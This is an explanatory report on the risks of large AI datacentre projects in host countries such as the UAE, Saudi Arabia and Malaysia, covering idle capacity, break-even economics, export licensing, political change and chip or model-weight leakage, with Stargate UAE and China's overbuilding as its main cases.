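# Risks of large AI datacentre buildouts in host countries: idle capacity, political change and technology leakage

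## What an AI datacentre abroad consists of and who controls each part

An AI datacentre is a building, or a group of buildings, full of processors that train and run artificial intelligence models. Most of the largest are in the United States. Since 2025 governments and companies have also announced very large ones in the United Arab Emirates (UAE), Saudi Arabia, Qatar and Malaysia, and nearly all of these depend on chips that American companies design. The host country is the country where the datacentre is, and the supplier country is the one whose law controls the export of the chips, at present mainly the United States.

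A company that builds a datacentre abroad deals with two governments instead of the one it would deal with at home. The host country has authority over the land and electricity, and the supplier country has authority over the chips. The company that runs the machines may neither own nor use them. Customers may not come, a government may change the rules after someone has spent the money, or the technology may reach people the supplier country meant to keep it from.

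Stargate UAE, in Abu Dhabi, is a useful example. On 15 May 2025, during a visit by President Donald Trump, the US and UAE governments unveiled a plan for a 5-gigawatt campus there, the largest outside the United States according to the U.S. Department of Commerce's *UAE and US Presidents attend the unveiling of Phase 1* (2025). A week later, six companies announced the first part of the campus, a 1-gigawatt cluster called Stargate UAE. *Global tech alliance launches 'Stargate UAE'* (mohamedbinzayed.ae, 2025) lists them as the Abu Dhabi AI company G42, OpenAI (the maker of ChatGPT), the cloud company Oracle, the chip designer Nvidia, the network equipment maker Cisco and the Japanese investment group SoftBank.

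### Megawatts, chips and models

The industry measures datacentres by electrical power, because power and cooling limit how many chips a building can hold. A megawatt (MW) is a million watts, and a gigawatt (GW) is a thousand megawatts, roughly the output of one large nuclear reactor. At full capacity, the Abu Dhabi campus could use as much power as a quarter of current UAE demand, according to *UAE's AI power advantage faces its biggest test yet* (Zanon, 2026). A capacity figure may count everything the site draws, including cooling, or only the power that reaches the computers, which engineers call IT power. It is also a maximum, so a building rated at 200 megawatts may have no chips in it.

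An AI chip is a processor built for training and running AI models, usually a graphics processing unit (GPU), which performs many simple calculations at once. To train a model, thousands of chips work together for weeks or months on a large body of data, adjusting the model weights, the numbers that determine what the model will do. Inference is running a trained model, for instance to answer a user's question. Training can take place almost anywhere with enough power and fast connections between the chips. Distance to the user matters more for inference because it adds delay. Both training and inference put a copy of the weights on the site, and anyone who copies them can run the model elsewhere.

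Two estimates suggest that an AI chip needs about 2 kilowatts, so a gigawatt could power about 500,000 chips. Lennart Heim, then at the RAND Corporation think tank, estimated that the 5-gigawatt campus would support up to 2.5 million of Nvidia's B200 chips, as reported in The National's *Trump AI diplomacy*. That is 2 kilowatts for each chip and its share of the surrounding equipment. Stargate UAE is to use Nvidia's GB300 system, which combines 72 AI chips with 36 ordinary processors, according to SiliconANGLE (2025). The analyst firm TrendForce estimated that one such system draws about 140 kilowatts, or 1.9 kilowatts per AI chip. At that rate, 200 megawatts would power about 1,400 systems containing 100,000 chips, according to The Times of Israel's *Stargate UAE AI datacenter to begin operation in 2026*.

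Two kilowatts per chip is therefore a fair rule for this generation of hardware, but it will not hold for later ones. Computing power also cannot be judged from a chip count unless the model of chip is known. *OpenAI Stargate UAE*, an entry in the research group Epoch AI's directory of large datacentres, therefore measures capacity in equivalents of the H100, an older Nvidia chip. Epoch AI expects the first 200 megawatts to provide 253,000 H100-equivalents and the full gigawatt to provide 2.02 million. Five times the power would bring eight times the computing, presumably because the later buildings would get newer chips.

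### From the land to the tenant

The planned campus would cover ten square miles (26 square kilometres) of Abu Dhabi and, according to the Commerce Department, run on nuclear, solar and gas power. Emirati law governs planning, labour, the grid connection and entry to the site, and state-controlled companies supply the power. The host government, unlike the supplier country, can therefore turn off the electricity or send in the police, regardless of any contract or foreign licence.

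Cheap electricity is one of the usual reasons for building in the Gulf. *7 Massive Gulf AI Infrastructure Projects Transforming Saudi Arabia, UAE & Qatar*, by the software company Usetech, gives prices of 5 to 6 US cents per kilowatt-hour in the region and 9 to 15 cents in the United States. A one-gigawatt datacentre running at full power all year uses 8.76 billion kilowatt-hours, so it would save about $260 million to $880 million a year at Gulf prices. Epoch AI puts the capital cost of a datacentre that size at $37.9 billion, so the availability of power, land and capital probably matters more than the price of electricity.

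G42 builds the campus through its subsidiary Khazna Data Centers. Unlike an ordinary private developer, G42 is controlled by Sheikh Tahnoun bin Zayed Al Nahyan, the UAE's national security adviser and a brother of its president, according to a Reuters report in The Straits Times, *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say* (2026). Reuters put the cost of the first gigawatt at $30 billion, somewhat below Epoch AI's estimate. In most such projects, the developer borrows part of the money against a long contract with an anchor tenant, the customer whose promise to pay makes lenders willing to finance the project. In Abu Dhabi, the state has enough capital to start without an anchor tenant, though it would still want the rental income.

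Nvidia designs the chips and contract manufacturers, mostly in Taiwan, make them, but the United States claims authority over their export wherever they are. An export licence is government permission to ship a controlled product to a named destination or user. The Commerce Department issues the licence and can attach conditions about who may use the chips and how the owner must guard them. American control continues after delivery, so an owner in Abu Dhabi could need permission again to send the chips on to a third country.

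Epoch AI judges that G42 will "likely" own the chips in Stargate UAE and that OpenAI will use them. Oracle may hold some too. The volumes depend on licences. SemiAnalysis' *AI Arrives in the Middle East* described an import quota of 500,000 top-tier chips a year under the May 2025 deal, of which G42 would keep a fifth. At 2 kilowatts per chip, G42's share would fill about 200 megawatts of datacentre capacity each year.

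The operator runs the datacentre day to day. It installs software, repairs machines, and decides who gets an account. OpenAI and Oracle are to operate Stargate UAE, with Nvidia supplying the systems and Cisco the network and its security, according to DC Post MEA's *Global Tech Alliance Launches Stargate UAE*. The article describes no technical task for SoftBank, a partner of OpenAI and Oracle in the parent Stargate venture, which builds AI infrastructure in the United States.

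The deal required American operators. Howard Lutnick, the US commerce secretary, wrote in May 2025 that Washington would authorise advanced datacentres abroad only if they worked with US-approved operators and cloud providers. He gave Google, Microsoft, Oracle, xAI, OpenAI and Amazon's cloud business as examples. The two governments also reserved the campus's computing for American hyperscalers (companies that run cloud computing at very large scale) and for approved cloud providers. This gives the supplier country leverage over the site through companies subject to its courts, and it also reduces the number of possible customers.

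The last layer is the tenant, which rents space or computing time. A tenant that rents space brings its own chips and pays by the kilowatt, while one that rents computing time uses someone else's chips and often pays by the chip-hour. OpenAI is both an operator of Stargate UAE and its expected main user. In *Introducing Stargate UAE*, OpenAI promised to make ChatGPT available across the UAE and to support its use in government, energy, healthcare, education and transport. Half a million chips is a lot of computing for a country of about eleven million people. OpenAI and the Commerce Department both pointed to the half of the world's population living within 2,000 miles (3,200 kilometres) of the site, but it is unclear how many of those people will be customers of this datacentre.

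Money also flows from the host to the tenant. The UAE agreed to invest in Stargate's American sites as part of the same deal. In November 2026, regional funds were reportedly discussing joining an OpenAI financing round of $20 billion to $30 billion (Lee, 2026, *OpenAI expands Abu Dhabi partnerships across energy, government, investment*). If that goes ahead, Emirati capital could help fund the building, the chips and the company that pays to use them. A tenant's contract protects a landlord less when the landlord's government has helped fund the tenant.

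### What is announced, under construction and running

The headline figure of 5 gigawatts is mostly a plan. In the table below, the chip counts follow from the 2-kilowatt rule.

| Part of the campus | Power | Chips | State in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First two buildings | 200 MW | 100,000 | Construction finished, commissioning starting |
| Rest of the Stargate UAE cluster | 800 MW | 400,000 | Preparations for the next phase under way |
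| Rest of the campus | 4 GW | 2 million | Announced, design under revision |

Khazna announced on 8 December 2026 that the two buildings were complete, according to Nagraj's *UAE–US AI Campus* (2026) and Telecompaper's *G42 reaches key construction milestones at UAE-US AI campus*. Epoch AI's entry of 18 November showed zero megawatts in operation. No one has yet shown that commissioning, the testing of power, cooling and computing equipment before normal use, is complete. The project is a little behind the schedule given a year earlier by Khaldoon Al Mubarak, head of the Abu Dhabi state investment company Mubadala. He said the 200 megawatts would be ready in the third quarter of 2026, as The National's *Stargate UAE's first phase to be completed in third quarter of 2026* (2025) reported. OpenAI had promised only that this capacity would go live in 2026, so Khazna had about three weeks left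 to meet that date when it announced the buildings were complete.

The other 800 megawatts may take longer than forecast. Epoch AI's median estimate for the full gigawatt is January 2028. Its optimistic case had work on eight more buildings starting in December 2025, but its most recent satellite image is from the month before. The first two buildings took about eighteen months from the clearing of the land. If the next phase is only starting now, the same pace would mean finishing in the middle of 2028, even with all eight buildings going up at once. Work may have begun earlier without being publicly reported.

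The remaining 4 gigawatts may never be built as the single campus the presidents unveiled. Six people familiar with the plans told Reuters in September 2026 that the UAE was revising them after Iranian attacks in the Gulf, and four of the six expected a network of sites across the country. G42 replied that work was progressing as planned. In October 2025, G42 was still in advanced talks with potential tenants for the later phases, including Google and Microsoft, according to Semafor's *Massive Stargate UAE data center takes shape* (2025).

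Saudi Arabia's counterpart to G42 is Humain, an AI company that the kingdom's sovereign wealth fund launched in May 2025. Usetech gives its targets as 1.9 gigawatts by 2030 and 6.6 gigawatts by 2034. Phenomenal World's *Nvidia in the Gulf* (2026) reports permission to import 18,000 units of the GB300 "server". This must mean single chips, because 18,000 complete systems of 72 chips would draw about 2.5 gigawatts, more than Humain plans to have by 2030. These first shipments would therefore need only about 36 megawatts. In August 2025 Humain said that it had begun building in Riyadh and Dammam and meant to open both sites in early 2026. A planned opening date is weak evidence that chips are running, as Abu Dhabi's missed third-quarter date shows, and the gigawatt figures are best read as ambitions.

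Johor, the Malaysian state across a narrow strait from Singapore, has no national champion and no single master plan. Singapore, short of land and power, stopped approving new datacentres in 2019 and later allowed only limited growth, so developers turned to Johor. They built a cluster of separate campuses under Malaysian and foreign owners, with tenants from both the United States and China. Several hundred megawatts were already running by 2025, which put Johor well ahead of Stargate UAE in operating capacity. Much of that capacity serves ordinary cloud computing, so the 2-kilowatt rule can't be used to estimate how many AI chips Johor has. The government there is mainly a regulator and a seller of power and permits, while in Abu Dhabi and Riyadh the state is also the investor.

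### What the parties want and what can go wrong

Host governments want an industry that can outlast oil or low-cost manufacturing, and computing on their own soil that they can rely on. *From Crude to Compute* (Middle East Institute, 2025) describes how the Gulf states pursue this with low energy costs, sovereign wealth and chip deals with Washington. The supplier country wants to keep the best chips from China while getting the rest of the world to build on its technology, which the White House adviser Sriram Krishnan called a way to "lock in the American tech stack". The companies want customers, and want others to provide the capital and electricity needed to serve them.

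These aims fit together well enough on the day of the announcement. Three risks arise afterwards.

Idle capacity is capacity that earns too little because too few customers pay to use it. The usual measure is utilisation, the share of available capacity in use. This figure depends heavily on whether one counts power, racks, rented chip-hours or busy chips. A datacentre that can no longer earn back what its owners spent on it is a stranded asset.

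Political change is a decision by the host or supplier country's government that alters who may use the site or on what terms. Examples include a refused export licence and a new tax on a finished datacentre. Such decisions can affect a site that is working perfectly.

Technology leakage occurs when chips, computing time or models reach a restricted entity, meaning a company, institution or state that the supplier country bars from having them. *America Makes AI Chip Diffusion Deal with UAE and KSA*, a 2025 essay on the forum LessWrong, distinguishes two of the three routes. The first is diversion, the movement of legally exported chips to a buyer or place that the licence or the law does not allow. The second is remote access, in which a user runs programs on the chips over a network without ever possessing them. The third is the theft of model weights, which the thief can then run on any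 sufficiently powerful hardware, without access to the datacentre or its chips.

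## How returns depend on use, prices and opening date

An AI datacentre costs almost as much to own when it is empty as when it is full, because most of the money goes into chips and the servers around them, which the owner buys before any customer uses them. Bank of America puts this IT equipment at about 80 percent of the capital cost of a current AI datacentre, according to *The Compute Coalition* (Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy, 2026), a study from the Carnegie Endowment, a Washington think tank. The study's own financial model uses Epoch AI's lower figure of about 70 percent.

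Owners replace the chips and servers every three to six years, while the building and its power and cooling systems last about fifteen. Epoch AI estimates a cost of $37.9 billion per gigawatt, which puts a 100-megawatt site at $3.8 billion, including about $2.7 billion for IT equipment. Spread over four years, the IT equipment costs $660 million a year, or $1.8 million a day. Electricity at full power would cost about $66 million a year at 7.5 US cents per kilowatt-hour, the price Phillips-Robins and colleagues assume for the United States. The investment research firm New Street Research makes more aggressive assumptions about power and still finds that IT equipment costs about seven times as much per year as electricity.

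Switching off idle chips therefore saves only part of the running costs, which are small compared with the upfront cost. The owner also cannot store unsold hours to sell next year, and by then a newer chip will do the same work for less.

### Four measures of utilisation

Utilisation can mean at least four different shares of a datacentre's capacity. Suppose a site has power and space for 50,000 chips. A tenant has signed for all of the power, so the landlord reports 100 percent utilisation. Only 40,000 chips (80 percent of capacity) are installed, customers rent 36,000 (72 percent), and 27,000 (54 percent) are running a program at a typical moment. A company could truthfully publish whichever figure looks best.

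Rented chip-hours matter most to the owner of the chips because they bring in revenue, but a rented chip may still be idle. In early December 2026, brokers described AI start-ups that had rented more capacity than they needed and were looking for someone to take it over, according to The Information's *Some AI Developers Are Renting Out Servers They Don’t Need*. The owner still gets paid, at least until the contract ends, but now competes with these start-ups for new customers. A landlord who rents out only space and power may not notice falling demand until a lease comes up for renewal.

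Phillips-Robins and colleagues assume that chips are in use 70 percent of the time. They expect a new set of chips to start with training, which keeps nearly all of them busy, and then move to inference, where use falls below 70 percent because demand fluctuates. They also cite a BloombergNEF forecast of 69 percent for 2035, but that figure is an average for all kinds of datacentres, so it is weak support for an assumption about AI chips. Use at a new site will also start below its long-run level. In the Carnegie model, a site reaches full operation a year after its first chips start running.

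### The break-even point

How much use does an owner need to cover its costs? Let N be the number of chips and u the share of the year's chip-hours that someone pays for. A year has 8,760 hours, so the owner sells u × N × 8,760 chip-hours. Each one brings in the rental price p and costs the owner v, the variable cost, which is mainly electricity. F is the yearly fixed cost, which the owner pays whether or not anyone rents the chips. The yearly profit is then

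u × N × 8,760 × (p − v) − F

and it is zero when

u* = F / (N × 8,760 × (p − v)).

Take a site of 100 megawatts with 50,000 chips and assume a fixed cost of $1 billion a year. These are illustrative inputs and do not describe any real datacentre. The site has 438 million chip-hours to sell each year, so the fixed cost is $2.28 for each available hour. What matters is the fixed cost for each hour sold:

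| Share of chip-hours sold | Fixed cost per chip-hour sold |
|---|---|
| 90 percent | $2.54 |
| 60 percent | $3.81 |
| 30 percent | $7.61 |

Raising utilisation from 30 to 60 percent cuts the cost of each hour used by $3.80, but going from 60 to 90 percent cuts it by only another $1.27. *AI and Energy*, a study of Saudi Arabia from the Riyadh energy think tank KAPSARC (Alshehri, AlFattani and colleagues, 2025), found the same pattern in its cost model, where most of the gain came as a datacentre moved from partial to steady use. Utilisation and hardware efficiency also affected project costs more than electricity tariffs did, which weakens Saudi Arabia's main selling point, cheap energy.

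With a variable cost of $0.30 per chip-hour, the site breaks even if it sells 62 percent of its chip-hours at $4 each, or 85 percent at $3. Below $2.58, it would lose money even if it sold every chip-hour of the year.

A site below its break-even point will usually stay open. Once the owner has paid for the chips, renting them out at any price above 30 cents loses less money than leaving them idle. Falling prices therefore do not remove the chips from the market, which is one reason a glut of computing can last.

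### How realistic the inputs are

The chip count is based on 2 kilowatts per chip. This matches OpenAI's site in Abilene, Texas, which had about 100,000 chips on a little over 200 megawatts in December 2025.

The Carnegie model's 100-megawatt site seems to have fewer chips. It earns nearly $200 million a month at $10 per chip-hour and 70 percent utilisation, which implies about 39,000 chips. The difference is probably because cooling and equipment other than AI servers use some of the 100 megawatts. With 39,000 chips and the same fixed cost, the break-even utilisation at $4 per chip-hour rises from 62 to 79 percent, and at $3 the site can't break even at all. These figures overstate the problem, because an owner with fewer chips would have paid less for them, but they show why it matters whether a capacity figure includes cooling.

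The fixed cost of $1 billion a year is plausible. On the figures above, the IT equipment costs $660 million a year over four years, and the rest of the site costs about $80 million a year over fifteen. That leaves $260 million a year for staff, maintenance, insurance and the return lenders and investors expect. A 6 percent return on $3.8 billion would take $230 million of that in the first year and less in later years, as the owner writes off the equipment.

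Returns depend heavily on how long the chips earn money. If they do so for six years instead of four, the fixed cost falls to about $780 million and the break-even point at $4 drops to 48 percent. If they last only three years, the break-even point rises to 75 percent. Nobody knows yet how long the current generation will last.

At 7.5 cents per kilowatt-hour, electricity for a chip that draws 2 kilowatts costs about 15 cents an hour. A variable cost of 30 cents an hour therefore leaves another 15 cents for everything else that varies with use. An idle chip also draws some power, so a little of the electricity cost belongs under F, but this has little effect on the result.

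The rental price is much harder to estimate, and prices of $3 and $4 are far below current rates for the newest chips. In the week to 28 November 2026, Nvidia's B200 rented for an estimated $9.52 an hour and its successor, the B300, for $10.85, according to EconoTimes' *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (2026). Both belong to the Blackwell generation, as do the chips planned for Stargate UAE. The H100, from the previous generation, was renting for about $3, though the figure depends on the measure. EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026) reported an index of actual transactions at $2.74 and a median advertised price of $3.53 in the same month.

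| Price per chip-hour | Where the price comes from | Break-even utilisation |
|---|---|---|
| $2.74 | H100, transactions, October 2026 | 94 percent |
| $3.00 | Illustrative | 85 percent |
| $3.53 | H100, advertised, October 2026 | 71 percent |
| $4.00 | Illustrative | 62 percent |
| $9.52 | B200, estimated, November 2026 | 25 percent |
| $10.85 | B300, estimated, November 2026 | 22 percent |

At today's Blackwell rents, the example site would break even by selling a quarter of its chip-hours. If actual B200 deals were as far below the published estimate as H100 deals are below advertised prices, the price would be about $7.40 and the site would need to sell 32 percent of its chip-hours to break even. The H100 rows give an idea of what a Blackwell site may face once its chips are as old as the H100 is now. They do not describe a real H100 datacentre, which would have its own costs.

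An owner must recover the cost over the whole life of the chips, so the average price matters more than the opening price. If rents start at $10 and fall by 30 percent a year, they average $6.33 over four years and the break-even rate of use is 38 percent. If rents halve every year, the break-even rate is 52 percent. Phillips-Robins and colleagues warn that the monthly revenue of their model site could drop from nearly $200 million to "tens of millions" before the owner replaces the chips. A fixed cost of $1 billion a year is $83 million a month, so even a site that is very profitable at first could be earning less than its costs by the end of each chip cycle.

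B200 rents for immediate use rose against this downward trend, by 28 percent between May and November 2026, according to figures from the data firm Silicon Data in TMTPost's *11月英伟达B200现货租赁价格较半年前上涨28%*. Prices rose by 22 percent for 12-month contracts and by 14 percent for 24-month contracts. The smaller rise for longer contracts suggests that customers expect the shortage to ease.

There are signs that the chip shortage is already passing. The Information's *Nvidia Chip Demand Tested by Unsold Servers, Falling Rental Rates* described a sudden excess of supply in late November, and SpaceX, which rents out chips in its own datacentres, cut its Blackwell rate from $15.50 to about $11 an hour, according to Parekh (2026), in *AI*. AI companies that rent chips charge their own customers by the token, a small unit of text. *AI prices are soaring and crashing at the same time* (Phillips, 2026) reported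 that token prices fell sharply in 2026 while chip rents rose. Companies used more AI, but their spending on it grew more slowly. AI companies whose own prices are falling can't pay rising rents for long unless their chips or models become more efficient at the same pace, or investors cover the gap.

### What a year's delay costs

The break-even formula covers one year of a site that is already open, while the Carnegie study by Phillips-Robins and colleagues covers a project's whole life, including the wait before it opens. They modelled the same 100-megawatt site in ten countries: Australia, Canada, Finland, France, Germany, India, South Korea, the UAE, the United Kingdom and the United States. The site runs for twelve years on Nvidia's GB200 system, with new chips every four years. They estimated construction and running costs, taxes and the opening date for each country. Revenue is the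 same everywhere, starting at $10 per chip-hour with 70 percent of chips in use, and prices fall as the chips age.

They then added up the cash flows in today's money, using a discount rate of about 6 percent a year after inflation, which is what capital costs a large technology company. At that rate, a dollar received a year later counts for about 94 cents. They also added a terminal value, an estimate of what the business would still be worth at the end of the twelve years, equal to eight times its average yearly earnings before interest, tax and depreciation. If earnings were level, the terminal value would make up about a third of the total before taxes and chip purchases, so a good part of the result depends on demand for AI computing in the late 2030s.

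The site in the United States comes out at roughly $10 billion. Opening a year late costs about $550 million of that, or 5.5 percent, which is more than any other change in cost or policy that they tested:

| Change to the US site | Value lost |
|---|---|
| One-year delay | $543 million |
| Electricity price doubles | $441 million |
| Loss of typical state tax incentives | $338 million |
| Three-month delay | $178 million |
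| 20 percent tariff on servers, with 60 percent of it passed on to the buyer | $172 million |
| Hot climate instead of a cool one | $60 million |

Phillips-Robins and colleagues give three reasons why delay is expensive. Revenue arrives later, capital already committed earns nothing, and a company that trains its own models falls behind competitors. Only the first seems to have much effect on the $543 million. Delaying $10 billion by one year at a 6 percent discount rate costs $566 million, almost the same amount. The model in effect delays the whole project, including the purchase of the chips.

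This fits a developer who learns of the delay early enough to postpone the chip order, which is often possible because chips usually arrive at the end of construction. A developer who already has the chips and is waiting for a grid connection is much worse off. In the worked example, a finished site with no power would lose most of its $1 billion in yearly fixed costs, and the chips would be a year older when it opened. Phillips-Robins and colleagues expect such cases to become more common if operators sign long-term contracts with fixed delivery dates. Borrowing makes a delay more damaging, because interest builds up during the wait and the lender may want to renegotiate.

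The individual figures are less precise than they appear because the model counts cash flows by calendar year. A delay that moves a large chip purchase into the next year can appear to save money. This is why a six-month delay costs $353 million but a full-year delay costs less than twice that.

### How long each country takes

The estimated time to power is 22 months in the UAE, 24 in the United States, 34 in the United Kingdom, 40 in South Korea and 42 in Germany. In most of the ten countries it is between two and three years. Each figure averages the time if the site waits for the grid (30 months in the United States) and the time if it starts on its own gas turbines (18 months). The estimates exclude the early work of finding land and getting permits, and the year it takes to fill the site.

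Phillips-Robins and colleagues had data on twenty American projects and express moderate to high confidence in their estimate for the United States, but moderate to low confidence in those for the other countries. The UAE figure depends largely on Epoch AI's forecast for a single project, Stargate UAE, which was still under construction. The companies announced that project in May 2025, so it will match the 22-month estimate if its first chips are running by March 2027. This looks achievable, since the buildings are finished and commissioning is about to start. The UAE's estimated two-month lead over the United States is smaller than the likely error in either country's estimate.

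The model ranks the UAE first and Germany last. A site in the UAE is worth 3.5 percent more than one in the United States, which ranks second. An extra year of delay would drop the United States to fifth, and opening nine months sooner would put it first. These rankings assume peace in the Gulf, and the UAE loses its lead in the study's war scenarios.

### Revenue matters more than location

The Carnegie study's main finding is that time to power matters most among the factors a government can influence directly. However, a 5 percent rise in revenue adds about 8.5 percent to the value of the site, which is more than a year's delay takes away. Value rises by a larger percentage than revenue because most costs stay the same, so nearly all of the extra revenue is profit.

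The UAE's 3.5 percent advantage is small. At the same ratio of 1.7 percent of value for each 1 percent of revenue, a site in the UAE would lose all of it if its revenue were about 2 percent lower than an American site's. That would happen if it used 68.5 percent of its chips instead of 70 percent.

Small changes in revenue affect profit even more at lower prices. At $4 per chip-hour and 70 percent utilisation, the example site makes a profit of about $134 million a year. A 5 percent change in price raises or lowers that profit by $61 million, or 46 percent. The Carnegie result of 8.5 percent assumes a price of $10 an hour, which gives wide margins.

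### Whether the UAE is cheaper than the United States

*Does the UAE Have an Advantage in Building Data Centers?*, from the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), found that the total cost of building and running a 100-megawatt datacentre was similar in the UAE and the United States. The United States had cheaper energy, a milder climate and an established industry, while the UAE had lower construction costs and fewer permitting delays. GovAI concluded that factors other than cost, such as subsidies, business that comes with Emirati investment, or a wish to hedge against delays at home, may explain why American companies want to build in the UAE.

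The Carnegie ranking is compatible with GovAI's findings because the two studies measure different things. GovAI added up costs and left out differences in how long a large site takes to connect to the grid, partly because there was too little data. Phillips-Robins and colleagues estimated value, so an earlier opening counts in the UAE's favour. They agree with GovAI that the UAE has no substantial cost advantage.

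The earlier opening may explain only part of the gap. If three months are worth $178 million, a two-month lead is worth about $120 million, or a third of the UAE's 3.5 percent gap. The rest presumably comes from taxes and construction costs, which also differ by country in the model, or from the model's rounding to whole years.

The evidence on energy prices is contradictory. *Datacenters in the Desert* (2025) gives 7.7 cents per kilowatt-hour for the UAE and 10.9 cents for Texas, the reverse of GovAI's finding. The all-in American price in the Carnegie model is 7.5 cents, slightly below that UAE figure. Large datacentres negotiate their own rates, so published tariffs may be a poor guide to what they pay. The disagreement matters little for returns, because a difference of 3.2 cents per kilowatt-hour changes the annual power bill of a 100-megawatt site at full power by $28 million, less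 than 3 percent of the fixed cost in the worked example.

The added costs from natural conditions in West Asia and the United States also seem to be roughly equal. *Moving bits instead of watts* (2026) estimates that water constraints add up to $1.50 per watt to construction costs in West Asia, while land adds up to $1.63 per watt in the United States. For 100 megawatts, that is up to $150 million and $163 million, or about 4 percent of the capital cost in each case.

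Cooling could upset this balance. Power usage effectiveness (PUE) is the power a site draws divided by the power that reaches its computers. The Carnegie model uses a PUE of 1.15 for the United States, while *The Environmental Cost of Digital Sovereignty* (2026) uses 1.80 for a small cluster in the UAE with evaporative cooling. At 1.80, 100 megawatts of site power would run 36 percent fewer chips than at 1.15. A PUE of 1.80 is probably too high for a large new site with liquid cooling, but nobody had built a datacentre of 100 megawatts or more in the UAE when GovAI did its study, so there were no operating data to settle the question.

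Neither study can show whether a site in the UAE would attract as many customers as one in Texas or charge them the same price. GovAI looked only at costs. Phillips-Robins and colleagues assumed equal revenue and then checked this against Google's and Amazon's cloud prices for chips of the H100's generation. Prices in most of the ten countries were within 10 percent of each other, and South Korea's were 23 percent higher. But a 10 percent difference in revenue would change the value of a site by about 17 percent, nearly five times the UAE's advantage. List prices also don't show how many chips customers rent, and the limits on who may use the Abu Dhabi campus could lower that number.

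## How AI computing capacity comes to stand idle

A chip earns money only if it has a powered building around it, people and software to keep it running, and a customer willing to pay more than its running costs for that kind of chip in that place. Capacity stands idle when any of these is missing. China, whose local governments built far ahead of demand in the early 2020s, has run into nearly all of these problems, and the Gulf states have run into some.

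### Building before there are customers

Chinese local officials had reasons to build datacentres even if nobody rented the chips. Construction raises a province's economic output straight away, and datacentres fitted the national leadership's priorities. Provinces therefore offered developers subsidies, cheap rent and tax breaks, according to *Abundant electricity isn't enough*, an article in the Australian Strategic Policy Institute's The Strategist. Shaanxi had not been chosen as a site for the national programme, but it built 22 large datacentres and three industrial parks in the hope of joining later.

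In April 2024, Shan Zhiguang, a director at the State Information Centre, a Chinese government research body, warned that many local governments were following equipment suppliers' sales plans instead of market demand, according to Pan's *Tech war*. EMARKETER's *From boom to bust* reports that property speculators also joined the buildout.

Lenders who insist on an anchor tenant stop some projects before they can become idle capacity. A state that pays with its own money does not face that check, which is the main reason to worry about idle capacity in the Gulf. The UAE's minister for AI has said that the country is expanding in measured steps and not building "blindly" ahead of demand.

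### Sites far from users and network links

The Chinese government launched a programme called Eastern Data, Western Computing in 2022 to move datacentres to the west of the country, where land is plentiful and wind and solar power are cheap. Solar power there could cost as little as 0.19 yuan per kilowatt-hour, against up to 0.43 yuan in parts of the east. That difference, a little over 3 US cents, would save the 100-megawatt example site in the previous section about $29 million a year. At $4 per chip-hour, the site would lose the same amount if the share of hours it sold fell by two percentage points.

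Many western sites lost far more than that. They had too few fibre-optic cables to move large volumes of data, so operators had to pay extra for transmission. They also had few customers nearby, and companies in the east kept processing their data there.

Latency, the delay that distance adds, is probably only part of the reason Chinese capacity stands idle, though reports often blame it. A signal in optical fibre covers about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so a server 2,000 kilometres away adds at least 20 milliseconds to each round trip. That matters for trading or games, but a user who waits several seconds for a chatbot's answer won't notice it. The same is true of Abu Dhabi, where the 3,200-kilometre radius that OpenAI advertises implies a minimum delay of 32 milliseconds. A lack of cables or customers is harder to overcome than these delays.

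### The wrong chips, and too few people to run them

US export controls kept Chinese companies from buying Nvidia's best chips, and many government-backed projects had tacit orders to prefer domestic ones. A former manager at the Chinese AI company SenseTime told Pan that domestic chips worked only with certain models. Customers who wanted to train or run foreign models needed Nvidia chips, so they went elsewhere. Chips from different domestic makers are also hard to combine into clusters of more than 10,000.

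A country can also have enough chips in total but lack what a particular customer needs, because training requires large clusters while inference can use small groups of chips. Helen Fang of the bank HSBC said that the idle government-backed centres tended to be either too small or far from the largest cities. Demand also varies by the hour. In Yicai Global's *China's Computing Power Sector Faces Resource Mismatch, Experts Say*, Zheng Zheng, a manager at a Shanghai network company, said that capacity was scarce at peak times and idle at others, with no off-peak discount to even out demand.

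Gulf datacentres mostly avoid the problem of incompatible chips because they buy the Nvidia systems that most AI software supports. Staff may be harder to find. Large clusters break down often, and customers will leave if nobody can fix them quickly. The Strategist lists a shortage of skilled and reliable operators among the reasons for China's idle capacity. Only about 15 percent of AI workers in the UAE were educated there, compared with over half in Saudi Arabia and nearly 70 percent in the United States, according to a workforce report cited in Just Security's *The Trump Administration Throws Gulf AI a Lifeline* (2026). This shows how much the UAE depends on foreign staff, but not that it has a shortage. The American operators of Stargate UAE can also bring their own engineers, if those engineers are willing to come.

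### Buildings that wait for chips

A finished datacentre can also stand idle because it has no chips, even though there may be plenty of customers. The Gulf has had this problem more than China. G42, in the UAE, had hoped for 100,000 chips a year, and Humain, in Saudi Arabia, had advertised 600,000 over three years. The United States did not give its first large approval until November 2025, for 35,000 Blackwell chips. Just Security describes this as enough to fill a 100-megawatt datacentre in each country, which makes sense only if each company could buy 35,000. At 2 kilowatts per chip, 35,000 chips would fill about a third of the first two buildings of Stargate UAE.

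By July 2026, only a "first batch" of chips, of unknown size, had reached G42. The Commerce Department then lifted most of its licence requirements for the UAE, though not for Saudi Arabia. If chips are late reaching Abu Dhabi after that, the cause is more likely to be suppliers, shipping or money than licensing.

### Newer chips and cheaper models

Datacentres can also lose customers after they open. Many Chinese datacentres were out of date before they were fully running, according to Tom's Hardware's *China's AI data center boom goes bust*. Their owners had expected a large number of Chinese companies to train their own models. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released a strong model that anyone could download, and many of those companies stopped training and ran existing models instead. Demand shifted to running models (inference), for which remote datacentres were poorly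 suited, and the Chinese market for rented computing capacity collapsed.

Old chips do not always lose value, however. Rent for the H100, a chip released in 2022, rose by almost 60 percent in the year to November 2026, according to 星島日報's *英偉達股價腰斬 舊款芯片租金反升六成* (2026). Some analysts attribute the rise to tight credit, presumably because companies that can't borrow to buy new chips rent old ones instead.

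The next test will come in early 2027, when about 50,000 of SpaceX's H200 chips, an improved version of the H100, become available to new tenants. Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, has decided not to renew its lease on them. SpaceX is offering them at about $5 an hour, 23 percent below the market rate, Parekh reports. A large number of new Nvidia chips should arrive at around the same time.

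### Where the figures on China come from

The most quoted figures on China's overbuilding come from an article that MIT Technology Review published in March 2025. It cites the market research firm KZ Consulting for the number of projects announced in 2023 and 2024, more than 500, and a state-affiliated industry association for the number finished and running by the end of 2024, at least 150. Two Chinese news outlets, Jiazi Guangnian and 36Kr, reported that up to 80 percent of the new capacity was unused. That figure is an upper limit and covers only the new capacity, not all of China's computing.

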